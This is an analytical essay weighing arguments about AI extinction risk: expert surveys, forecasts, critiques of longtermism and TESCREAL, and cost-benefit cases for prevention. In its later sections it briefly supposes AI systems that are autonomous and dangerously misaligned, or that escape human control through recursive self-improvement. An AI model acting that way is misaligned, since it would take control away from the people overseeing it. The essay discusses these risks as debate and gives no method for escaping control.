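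AI Impacts had written to about 4,270 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. It assigned questions to respondents at random, and only 162 answered the one behind the claim, which asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, which means that at least half of the 162, or 81 people, put the probability at 10% or more. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (and no relation of Margaret Mitchell), went through these numbers in an April 2023 article that asked whether half of AI researchers really believed this.

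The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Another group gave a median of 5% when asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advances. Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that the answers were not careful calculations. Wording affected timelines even more. Respondents gave a median of about 2060 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2164 for machines that could do every occupation, though an occupation is a collection of tasks.

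AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in the autumn of 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and the median estimate was again 5% or 10%. The forecast date for machines that could do every task moved to 2047 and the date for automating every occupation moved to 2116, so the wording still changed the forecast by almost seventy years.

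The 2023 results largely resolve the complaint that 81 people were too few. But most of those invited again did not reply, and people who think about AI risk may be more likely to answer a survey about it. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor raised a further objection that a larger sample cannot fix. They argued that averaging many guesses improves accuracy only when the errors differ, and that AI researchers share a bias because many of them entered the field believing that AI would change the world. The surveys show that a large minority of the researchers who answered took extinction seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that the chance of extinction is 10%.

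### Exam scores, "Sparks" and criti-hype

When the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", it cited two documents that were only days old. In the first, a technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. In the second, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft described months of experiments with an early version of GPT-4. Among other tasks, they asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code and to work out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that one could reasonably see the model as an early, incomplete form of AGI, but admitted that their approach was informal and partly subjective.

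In AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan objected that a test designed for people reveals little about how useful a language model is in the real world. An exam can test just a few of a lawyer's abilities because people who have those tend to have the others. A language model may have learned to answer the questions but still be unable to handle a case. The "Sparks" experiments were broader, but outside researchers could not repeat them on the same version of the model, and Microsoft, whose researchers ran them, had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

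The best reply is that even an exam that measures legal skill poorly can show that one model is far better than the last. A jump from the bottom tenth to the top tenth in a single generation was a reason to expect further improvement, but predicting how much and how soon still required extrapolation. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that bigger models were the main source of progress by then. They thought developers were getting more out of connecting existing models to other software, and expected new abilities and risks to come from thousands of such applications.

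Kapoor and Narayanan called the pause letter an example of "criti-hype", a word the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns the promise into a threat. A critic who warns that a product will transform the world terribly also helps the company sell it. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the letter portrayed AI companies as "creators of otherworldly tools" and gave them an excuse for secrecy, since a developer can say that a dangerous model has to be kept private. OpenAI had already mentioned misuse when it explained why it was releasing so little information about GPT-4.

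The charge is fair when applied to the letter's evidence. The letter relied on what a company and its largest investor reported about their own product, and nobody independent had checked those reports. But a self-serving claim can still be true, and the charge of criti-hype doesn't show which claims are false. The charge is also weak against Cotra, who published before GPT-4 existed. For algorithmic progress, she relied on an image-recognition paper by OpenAI researchers, who had found that the computation needed halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she suspected that progress on a narrow task would overstate progress towards transformative AI, whereas someone repeating a company's hype would more likely have chosen a faster one.

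### What the Metaculus forecasts were about

Alexander noted in early 2022 that Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2052, the same as Cotra's. An earlier AI Impacts survey of 352 experts had produced 2062. He found the agreement slightly suspicious. The Metaculus forecasters could have read Cotra's report, so their median may not have been an independent check on hers. The experts had answered before she wrote it, but everyone might have been repeating the same conventional guess.

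Narayanan and Kapoor objected to how one forecasting question defined its terms. By 2024, over 1,300 forecasters had given a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that number, and wrote that if "parity" had carried its ordinary meaning, they would have supported making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. But the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they considered too weak even to help predict whether AI would replace workers.

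Metaculus needs questions that somebody can settle, and exam results are easy to check. But defining AGI more exactly may make the answer less relevant to what people fear. Such forecasts still have some value. Narayanan and Kapoor approved of forecasting milestones, especially economic ones, because the events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record. They wanted better milestones, such as how AI changes the way people do their jobs.

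### The case against probabilities of extinction

They made no such allowance for forecasts of extinction. Their 2024 essay sorts the ways of justifying a probability into three kinds and argues that all three fail for AI.

An inductive estimate is based on past cases. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has argued that even events that look unique belong to a broader class. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but forecasters could compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this for geopolitics but thought that extinction by AI was much less like any past event, for the reasons given above.

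A deductive estimate comes from a theory that people have good reason to trust, such as the physics of asteroid impacts. For AI, the closest equivalent is the comparison with the brain's computation, which the critics called far more tenuous.

That leaves subjective estimates, which a forecaster can defend only with a track record. Their imaginary forecaster who never goes below 1% was meant to show that such a record is no help with very small probabilities. The 1% floor, ε, matters only for the fraction ε of events whose true probability is lower, and for those events it adds an average loss of about ε under the logarithmic scoring rule. The forecaster therefore loses about ε² per forecast. Random luck in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, N, so the loss becomes visible when 1/√N is about as small as ε², or when N is about 1/ε⁴. With ε at 0.01,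 N is about a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it is about a trillion.

The logarithmic rule also penalizes mistakes unequally. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who says 1% when the truth is one in a million loses almost nothing. A forecaster who is unsure therefore does better to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that self-selection among forecasters made this worse, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and worry about AI may have drawn some members in. Evidence had not corrected any such bias. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, reported that few participants changed their minds in months of debate, though they could earn money by persuading others.

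Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned how officials use such numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put her probability of AI doom at 15% and called this optimistic, which bewildered experts. In their view, researchers were expressing vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turned back into vague fears.

The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed these objections as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief that anyone can hold about anything. This reply misses Narayanan and Kapoor's point. They said they had no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they objected to governments restricting people's freedom because of numbers that nobody could justify to a sceptic. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at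 Metaculus, is a better answer. It argues that numbers make people accountable, because they reveal over time who predicts AI progress well. Somebody who says only that the risk is "serious" or "remote" can never be wrong. This works for forecasts of AI progress, which can be checked within a few years, but it cannot work for forecasts of extinction, because the record would come too late.

### Whether the argument also counts against low estimates

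Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the burden of justification concerns what governments may do, so it does not support a confident low estimate. They acknowledged that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but found those reasons less persuasive and left them out. Their argument can remove a reason to believe the risk is 10% without giving a reason to believe it is 0.01%.

Richards and colleagues wrote that "the unknowns grow exponentially" as forecasts reach further ahead, yet they also called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and expected robotics to keep lagging behind software. They based the low estimate on AI's dependence on human labour and supplies, but that reason holds only while the dependence lasts, and how long it will last is one of the unknowns. Counting past deaths doesn't help estimate the risk either. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight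 reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but that this figure would describe existing technology and not the systems people fear.

In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher David Thorstad says he doesn't think existential risk is very high. He complains that the more speculative claims about it lack the evidence that effective altruists demand of a health charity. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to spend money on a claim, but it is a reason to think the claim false only to the extent that we would expect evidence to have turned up by now.

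Even people who accept the same general approach can get very different answers. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest whose organisers had treated 7% to 35% as a plausible range, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, largely by accounting for the uncertainty in each step. Multiplying several factors that could each be off by orders of magnitude gives a lopsided result that a single average hides, with a small chance that the danger is very great and a large chance that it is slight.

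Confidence in long timelines is slightly easier to justify than confidence in a low probability of extinction, because forecasts of AGI have a track record. People have predicted AGI many times, and by 2023 every predicted date that had passed was wrong. That is a reason to distrust any particular early date, but it cannot show that AGI is at least fifty years away, since we would expect to see failed predictions whether AGI was near or distant.

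More uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean later timelines, either. A reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that if Cotra's distribution should be wider, it should be wider at both ends, which raises the chance of AGI by 2030. The critique describes an earlier view that AGI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and says that Cotra's report did little to change it. A uniform distribution over that range still gives about a one-in-nine chance that AGI is 10 to 20 years away.

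Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, agreed and asked whether the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

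## The argument that the framing changed and the ideology did not

Someone can accept that AI might kill people now alive and still distrust the people warning about it. The rebranding charge is that people who had worried for years about trillions of future lives began to talk about the living because it persuaded more listeners, while their commitments did not change. Several critics made parts of this accusation, though not all of them put it so plainly.

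### How longtermism was sold

Torres had been a longtermist before turning against the movement. *Selling "longtermism"* (2022) is Torres's Salon article about the publicity for *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded effective altruism. The article's best evidence is a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill weighed two definitions of "longtermism". Under the weaker definition, longtermists are particularly concerned that the long run goes well, while under the stronger one, they believe the long run is what people should be most concerned about. MacAskill thought the stronger view "probably right" and had first proposed it as the definition, but he settled on the weaker because much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, would find it attractive. If the public accepted that much, he wrote, the movement would achieve most of what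 it wanted.

MacAskill later gave another reason in a comment under *Long termism vs existential risk*. He said that he was more confident of the weaker claim, and that the stronger one usually implies the same actions anyway. Both reasons can be sincere. But the comment partly supports Torres, because if the two views lead to the same actions, people can back those actions without hearing the more radical view.

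Other parts of the article rest on guesses about motive. MacAskill and a colleague had estimated in 2021 that the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ digital people, conscious beings in simulated worlds, yet his book hardly mentions them. He said he had run out of space, but Torres suspected he was afraid of sounding strange. Torres also thought that Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher in the movement, had put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at one in six because that figure was alarming enough to attract money without making the situation seem hopeless. Torres gives no evidence that Ord reasoned this way.

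Torres could not yet accuse longtermists of dropping the word in September 2022, because they were still promoting it. The article shows that at least one leader had chosen his public wording partly for its appeal, which makes it easier to believe that longtermists later changed their wording for the same reason.

### The pause letter as a longtermist document

Six months later, in a statement for DAIR, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell wrote that they were not surprised to see the pause letter come from "a longtermist organization like the Future of Life Institute", although the letter does not use the word "longtermist". They described the institute as broadly in favour of a future in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonize space and create trillions of digital people. The letter mentions none of this, so they were judging it by the beliefs they attributed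 to its publisher. They were "dismayed" that so many computing professionals had signed, which suggests that they did not regard every signatory as a longtermist.

Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* similarly called the pause letter longtermist and compared the extinction statement to it. Gebru went further in May 2023, after Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Nick Bostrom, whose work on existential risk had influenced longtermists. According to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023), she tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. The citation is poor evidence of that, since the pause letter cited Gebru's own paper before any other and was not taken to mean that the Future of Life Institute had aligned itself with her.

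### The seven ideologies as one bundle

Gebru and Torres set out the theory behind these remarks in a paper they were already discussing in 2023 and published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the paper as arguing that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

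The acronym lists the ideologies roughly in the order they appeared. Transhumanists want to redesign human beings with technology, and Torres treats the next three ideologies as variations on that aim. Extropianism was the organised movement's original name, singularitarians expect runaway technological progress to bring about utopia, and cosmists look forward to merging with machines. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded around the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason better. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism.

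In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres gives several reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one. They share origins, since each grew out of earlier ones and the boundaries between them have blurred. Torres traces them back to eugenics partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Their members also overlap. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both extropians before Bostrom became a founding figure of longtermism and Yudkowsky of rationalism. Finally, the ideologies share a vision of the future in which AGI makes people immortal and helps their descendants fill the universe.

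Finally, they have influenced the companies that build AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute whom Torres counts as a TESCREAList, was an early investor in DeepMind. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but considers the bundle just as important in explaining the pursuit of AGI.

Torres applies this directly to the near-term framing, calling longtermism "a major reason" for the alarm about AGI arriving soon. To a longtermist, Torres writes, the worst part of an AGI catastrophe would be the trillions of people never born, and the deaths of the eight billion now living would come second. Torres also cites a calculation by Bostrom. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² digital lives. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save an expected

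10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

That is more than Bostrom's own total of a hundred billion times a billion. If such calculations are sound, a tiny reduction in risk could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today.

One of Torres's examples is a reply Yudkowsky wrote in March 2023 to someone who asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky said there should be enough survivors for "a viable reproductive population", since that would leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the message, according to The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023). For people now alive, a disaster with a few thousand survivors is almost as bad as one with none, so a large difference between them has to come from concern for future generations. The reply is good evidence that Yudkowsky has this concern, but little evidence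 that Hinton or Bengio does.

### Who spoke of rebranding

The renaming that Gebru and the researcher Mollie Gleiberman described was the adoption of the word "longtermism". In 2022 Gebru called longtermism "eugenics under a different name", The Star reported. Gleiberman wrote in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that transhumanists' agenda from the early 2000s was "now rebranded as 'longtermism'".

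Torres came closer to describing a retreat from the word "longtermism" in a Truthdig remark about Altman, who had questioned longtermism's "branding". Torres wrote that Altman was nonetheless gesturing at longtermism when he said that "galaxies are indeed at risk". The remark implies that someone can keep the idea while disliking the label, but not that a movement dropped the label to hide the idea.

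In November 2023 Barnes (2023), an effective altruist, complained more explicitly in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that the movement had gone from hype about MacAskill's book to "essentially disowning the word longtermism", with hardly any admission that this had happened or why. The preferred term was now "global catastrophic risk". A reader who worked on AI safety but was not a longtermist objected to explaining the change as public relations, because the new term included people who shared her views. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, uses the word "rebranding" for a different change, in which people now present themselves as working on AI safety instead of effective altruism, and adds that this is not always a mistake.

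According to *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres*, MacAskill proposed the term "longtermism" in October 2017 for a group of views that had previously had no name. Someone who warned about extinction in 2014 without mentioning longtermism was therefore not avoiding the word, and its absence from a 2023 letter proves little by itself.

### What the charge needs to be true

The rebranding charge holds only if the same people kept the same commitments and changed the name to avoid objections. The easiest condition to check is whether the same people are involved. Bostrom was originally on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, and MacAskill has since written about preparing for superintelligence, in work that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, cited in a 2025 position paper. But people who had honestly changed their minds could also still be involved,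 so this overlap doesn't show that their commitments stayed the same.

"The same commitments" is ambiguous because a longtermist who fears AI holds both a factual belief that AI could kill everyone and a moral belief about how much future people count. Only the moral belief is longtermism. Someone who gives up the moral belief and keeps the factual one will sound much the same in public, but has not preserved the ideology under another name.

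The condition about motive requires evidence of why people changed their wording. They may drop a word because listeners misunderstand it, or because listeners understand it and object. Only the second reason fits the charge. Critics who speak of an old ideology under a new name can mean different things, depending on which condition they have in mind.

### Three versions of the charge

In *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, published in Techdirt after March 2024, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" and alleges that its founders planned from the start to mislead donors and recruits. She quotes their forum posts at length. In 2011 an influential member told a high-school student that a careers organisation in the movement was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning existential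 risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only as a way of drawing people towards "the actual plot". In 2015 Alexander, who later defended the near-term framing, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

Gleiberman had already documented the pattern in 4,836 texts by people and organisations in or close to the movement. She found that the movement promoted poverty relief to the public and new recruits, while core members discussed AI and existential risk. Nick Beckstead, for instance, spoke to the media about giving to the distant poor while working on a thesis about the overwhelming importance of the far future.

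These quotations are damaging, but they show some effective altruists keeping quiet about AI risk in 2011 and 2015, and by 2023 they were talking about it openly. To show that they were concealing longtermism in 2023, critics would need messages advising people to talk about those alive today because mentioning future generations put listeners off. Gleiberman herself has "no doubt" that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good. A 2019 guide that Weiss-Blatt quotes also told members to mention a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled, though it admitted that poverty was easier to talk about.

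In a milder version of this criticism, people found a new argument for an old conclusion. *The past and future of AI safety*, a From the New World newsletter article hostile to the proposed California AI law SB 1047, argues that during the fight over the bill, effective altruism's "original sci-fi logic" disappeared into familiar arguments about terrorism, social media and party politics. This can happen without anyone lying. In his comment, MacAskill recommended "a toolkit of memes" for different audiences, and a person can believe every item in such a toolkit.

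When someone keeps a conclusion but replaces the argument for it, it is still reasonable to suspect that the first argument was never the real reason, and to check the new one carefully. If someone first wanted a pause for the sake of people in the year 3000 and now wants one for the sake of people alive in 2030, the new case depends on evidence about 2030, whatever they used to think.

A third possibility is that people adopt concepts without noticing the values built into them. Bostrom's list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children and so lower the species' intelligence. Someone who borrows the category of existential risk from Bostrom may not know this. In its summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Globaia notes that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to the seven ideologies.

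This version of the argument does not depend on anyone having a bad motive, and it fits the paper's historical argument better than a claim of concealment does. It is hard to test, because people who deny the influence may not have noticed it. The best check is to see which earlier ideas later writers kept. In a response to Torres's *The Case Against Longtermism*, Belfield conceded that many criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that newer accounts of longtermism, including Ord's and MacAskill's, avoid the same problems. The extinction statement contains even less of Bostrom's ethics, because it refers only to extinction and leaves out humanity's potential.

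### Brennan's reply and Torres's answer

The blogger Ozy Brennan replied to Torres in Asterisk, a magazine that effective altruists founded. Brennan was a defender who had already noticed the discrepancy, having complained in 2017 that people who gave only to AI safety were writing introductions to effective altruism full of examples about poverty.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders see what opponents in the AI debate have in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that AI will shape the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. The term "liberal democracy" would similarly help a medieval peasant understand why Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on so much. But Brennan objects that Torres infers from the debate's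 shared assumptions that everyone in it holds the same beliefs, when an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

Brennan also denies that the alarming thought experiments guide what people do. People who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, and no significant number of them have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance because so many digital minds are at stake. Philosophers in these movements mostly treat Bostrom-style calculations as paradoxes to solve. Brennan sees the real disagreement as factual and says "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". On this view, whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years.

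That is right about people who think extinction is fairly likely, but it is less convincing for very low estimates. A one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than many ordinary dangers cause. Such a small risk becomes a global priority only if future generations count heavily.

Torres answers the complaint about disagreement by arguing that these groups differ over how to reach the same future. The Truthdig article already described a range of positions, from "doomers" to "accelerationists", with the Future of Life Institute among the moderates. In a later article, Torres contrasted effective altruism with effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, but concluded that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". DAIR quotes this passage. Torres accepts that not every TESCREAList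 holds the most radical views, but maintains that the most influential ones often do.

This is a fair defence of the bundle as intellectual history. The bundle is less useful for classifying individuals, partly because Torres gives two definitions of "TESCREAList" in the same article. The first is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and the second is anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The second definition includes an effective altruist who reads LessWrong and has no interest in space or immortality. Even an accurate account of a warning's disreputable origins would not settle whether the warning is true.

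Nor does wanting to stop AI reveal a longtermist. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research too, perhaps a permanent one.

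## The defenders' argument that a near date makes longtermism unnecessary

In April 2022, Scott Alexander complained in *Long termism vs existential risk* that effective altruists were making AI risk harder to explain than necessary, often by first asking people to accept that someone born in the year 30,000 matters as much as anyone alive now. He suggested starting instead with Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. If that forecast was right, he argued, AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know", at least if you were under about fifty.

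Alexander called this wording deliberately inflammatory, but the reasoning is ordinary. People who expect to die in a disaster have a reason to prevent it, whatever they think about future generations. He thought the same was true of pandemics and nuclear war, since the average project that longtermist funds supported was meant to prevent a disaster within the next 10 to 30 years.

He also expected better objections, because critics would have to ask whether there was really a high chance of everyone dying soon, rather than whether anyone can predict an action's effects on the year 30,000. He was right that the chance of everyone dying soon is the thing to question, but Cotra's forecast gives only the first factor in the three-factor formula.

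Alexander went on to claim that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the next century would rarely disagree in practice. To produce a disagreement, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options come out equal:

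1 billion × 0.1 = 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million deaths averted, or the equivalent

Someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either option. A longtermist would much rather prevent the war, because of the generations who would otherwise never be born. Alexander admitted that he had rigged the example, and said that nobody gets the chance to end a billion people's poverty with certainty. He could think of real projects that appeal mainly to longtermists, such as raising economic growth by 0.01% a year, which would compound over many centuries, but he rarely saw longtermists working on them.

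### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, and that saving that many through charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply, would cost about $30 million. His figures imply a population of seven billion and a cost of roughly $4,300 per life. The arithmetic is correct, but the population is a little low; with eight billion people, the same chance is worth 8,000 lives, or about $34 million.

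The break-even price is $30 million. Donors who care only about people alive today should fund work to prevent extinction if a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk costs less than that, and a malaria charity if it costs more. Alexander thought $30 million would probably buy a much larger reduction. He gave no evidence for this, and he said in the same sentence that nobody can reliably calculate probabilities so small, which would also make it impossible to check how much the $30 million had reduced the risk.

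The value of a larger or smaller reduction follows from the same multiplication:

expected lives saved = people alive × reduction in the probability of extinction

Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 expected lives out of eight billion, worth about $3.4 billion at Alexander's rate. Cutting it by one ten-billionth of a percentage point, or one in a trillion, saves 0.008 expected lives, worth about $34. A longtermist who expected a quadrillion future people would count that second reduction as saving a thousand more lives and might still pay millions for it, but someone who counts only people alive today would not. Torres's complaint about Bostrom, that a minute reduction in risk could justify almost any sacrifice, therefore does not apply to the argument based only on living people.

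The date only determines whether the 800,000 are people alive today or people not yet born. It is not a factor in the multiplication, so a short timeline does not make a small reduction in risk any larger, apart from any effect on the time left to prepare.

### Closer than retirement

A month after the pause letter, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the near-term argument to a much larger audience in a Time essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He believed humanity was in that position with AI, based on the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

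Tegmark quoted Hinton's CBS interview for the date and added a Metaculus forecast that superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year. He thought this would happen through recursive self-improvement, for which he cited the mathematician I. J. Good. Tegmark concluded that superintelligence was "even more short-term than e.g. climate change and most people's retirement planning".

The comparison with retirement is better than the one with climate change. People save for a date thirty years away without thinking they are doing it for distant generations. Climate change is already doing damage, so it is longer-term than superintelligence only if we compare their worst possible effects.

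The asteroid is a more misleading comparison, because the AI researchers in the survey had no equivalent of the physics that astronomers rely on. It does work as a reply to people who thought that talk of extinction distracted from other problems. Tegmark listed more than a dozen such problems, including discrimination, surveillance and job losses, and wanted more attention for all of them, but he thought it would be absurd to keep quiet about an asteroid for the sake of climate policy. Later in the essay he hoped that aligned superintelligence could help humanity flourish for billions of years across the cosmos. Many longtermists share that hope, but his argument for acting now does not depend on it.

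Yoshua Bengio was less confident about dates. In June 2023, he answered twenty-two objections in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023), partly, he said, because he wanted someone to convince him there was no need to worry. His 95% confidence interval for superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had estimated 20 to 100 years. He accepted that it might still take decades and said he hoped it would.

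Bengio's case did not depend on the early end of that range. He pointed out that people prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, and that societies and governments adapt slowly. One of his imaginary sceptics said that rational people should heavily discount risks that are distant or hard to model. Bengio agreed that uncertainty should count, but thought that the size of the harm should count too. He also distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain", arguing that when a scenario is plausible overall and only its details are unclear, the right response is to work out the details. This is a good answer to anyone who treats vagueness as proof of a low probability, but it has less force against Bender and Hanna, who deny that the scenario is plausible.

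Bengio invited experts to work through the risk for themselves by estimating four probabilities, on the assumption that governments made no relevant changes:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A happens, someone will instruct a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
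- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

He combined them as

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The bracket is then 0.44, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2, or 4.4%. In this example, confidence in the defences affects the risk far more than doubt about the date. Halving the probability of superhuman AI within ten years lowers the risk to 2.2%, while keeping the original timeline and raising confidence in the defences from 80% to 99% lowers it to 0.22%.

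The result is the probability of a catastrophe, not only of extinction, because Bengio also counted severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophes. The formula doesn't refer to future generations, so a person could use it without having any view about them.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström proposed that people stop calling AI safety a "long-term" issue. He noted that many leading experts thought the critical breakthrough might come within the decade, so the label could only confuse people. He treated whether the danger was real as a separate question, and it is the one on which the critics and defenders disagree most.

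### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the most detailed case for protecting the living. They argue that democratic governments should not base policy on the longtermist argument, because voters would not accept what it implies. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Both men were close to the longtermist movement. When the paper came out, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

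They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of disaster over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

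Shulman and Thornley propose measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control agreements and research on AI safety. They expect the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

They put a value on that using the method American regulators apply to road safety and pollution. Economists find out how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That figure is the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation used in 2021.

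Since at least five out of nine people would die in a global catastrophe, a reduction of 0.1 points in its probability lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount that benefit by 7% a year:

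181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit alone, about $517 billion, is enough to justify the spending. The calculation excludes everyone outside the United States.

The weakest part of the argument is its estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but it is still the sort of judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not act on. On the same cautious assumptions, a reduction of less than about 0.06 percentage points would not be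 worth $400 billion.

AI is also a small part of the plan. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, out of an itemised total of about $320 billion, and most of the rest is for pandemics. They show that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only made another COVID-19 somewhat less likely, and events on that scale happen about once a century. Nobody can defend the AI spending that way, because there is no past frequency to use. But the AI spending also has much less to achieve, since at the values above, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. That is easy to believe for someone who accepts Ord's 10%, but not for someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy.

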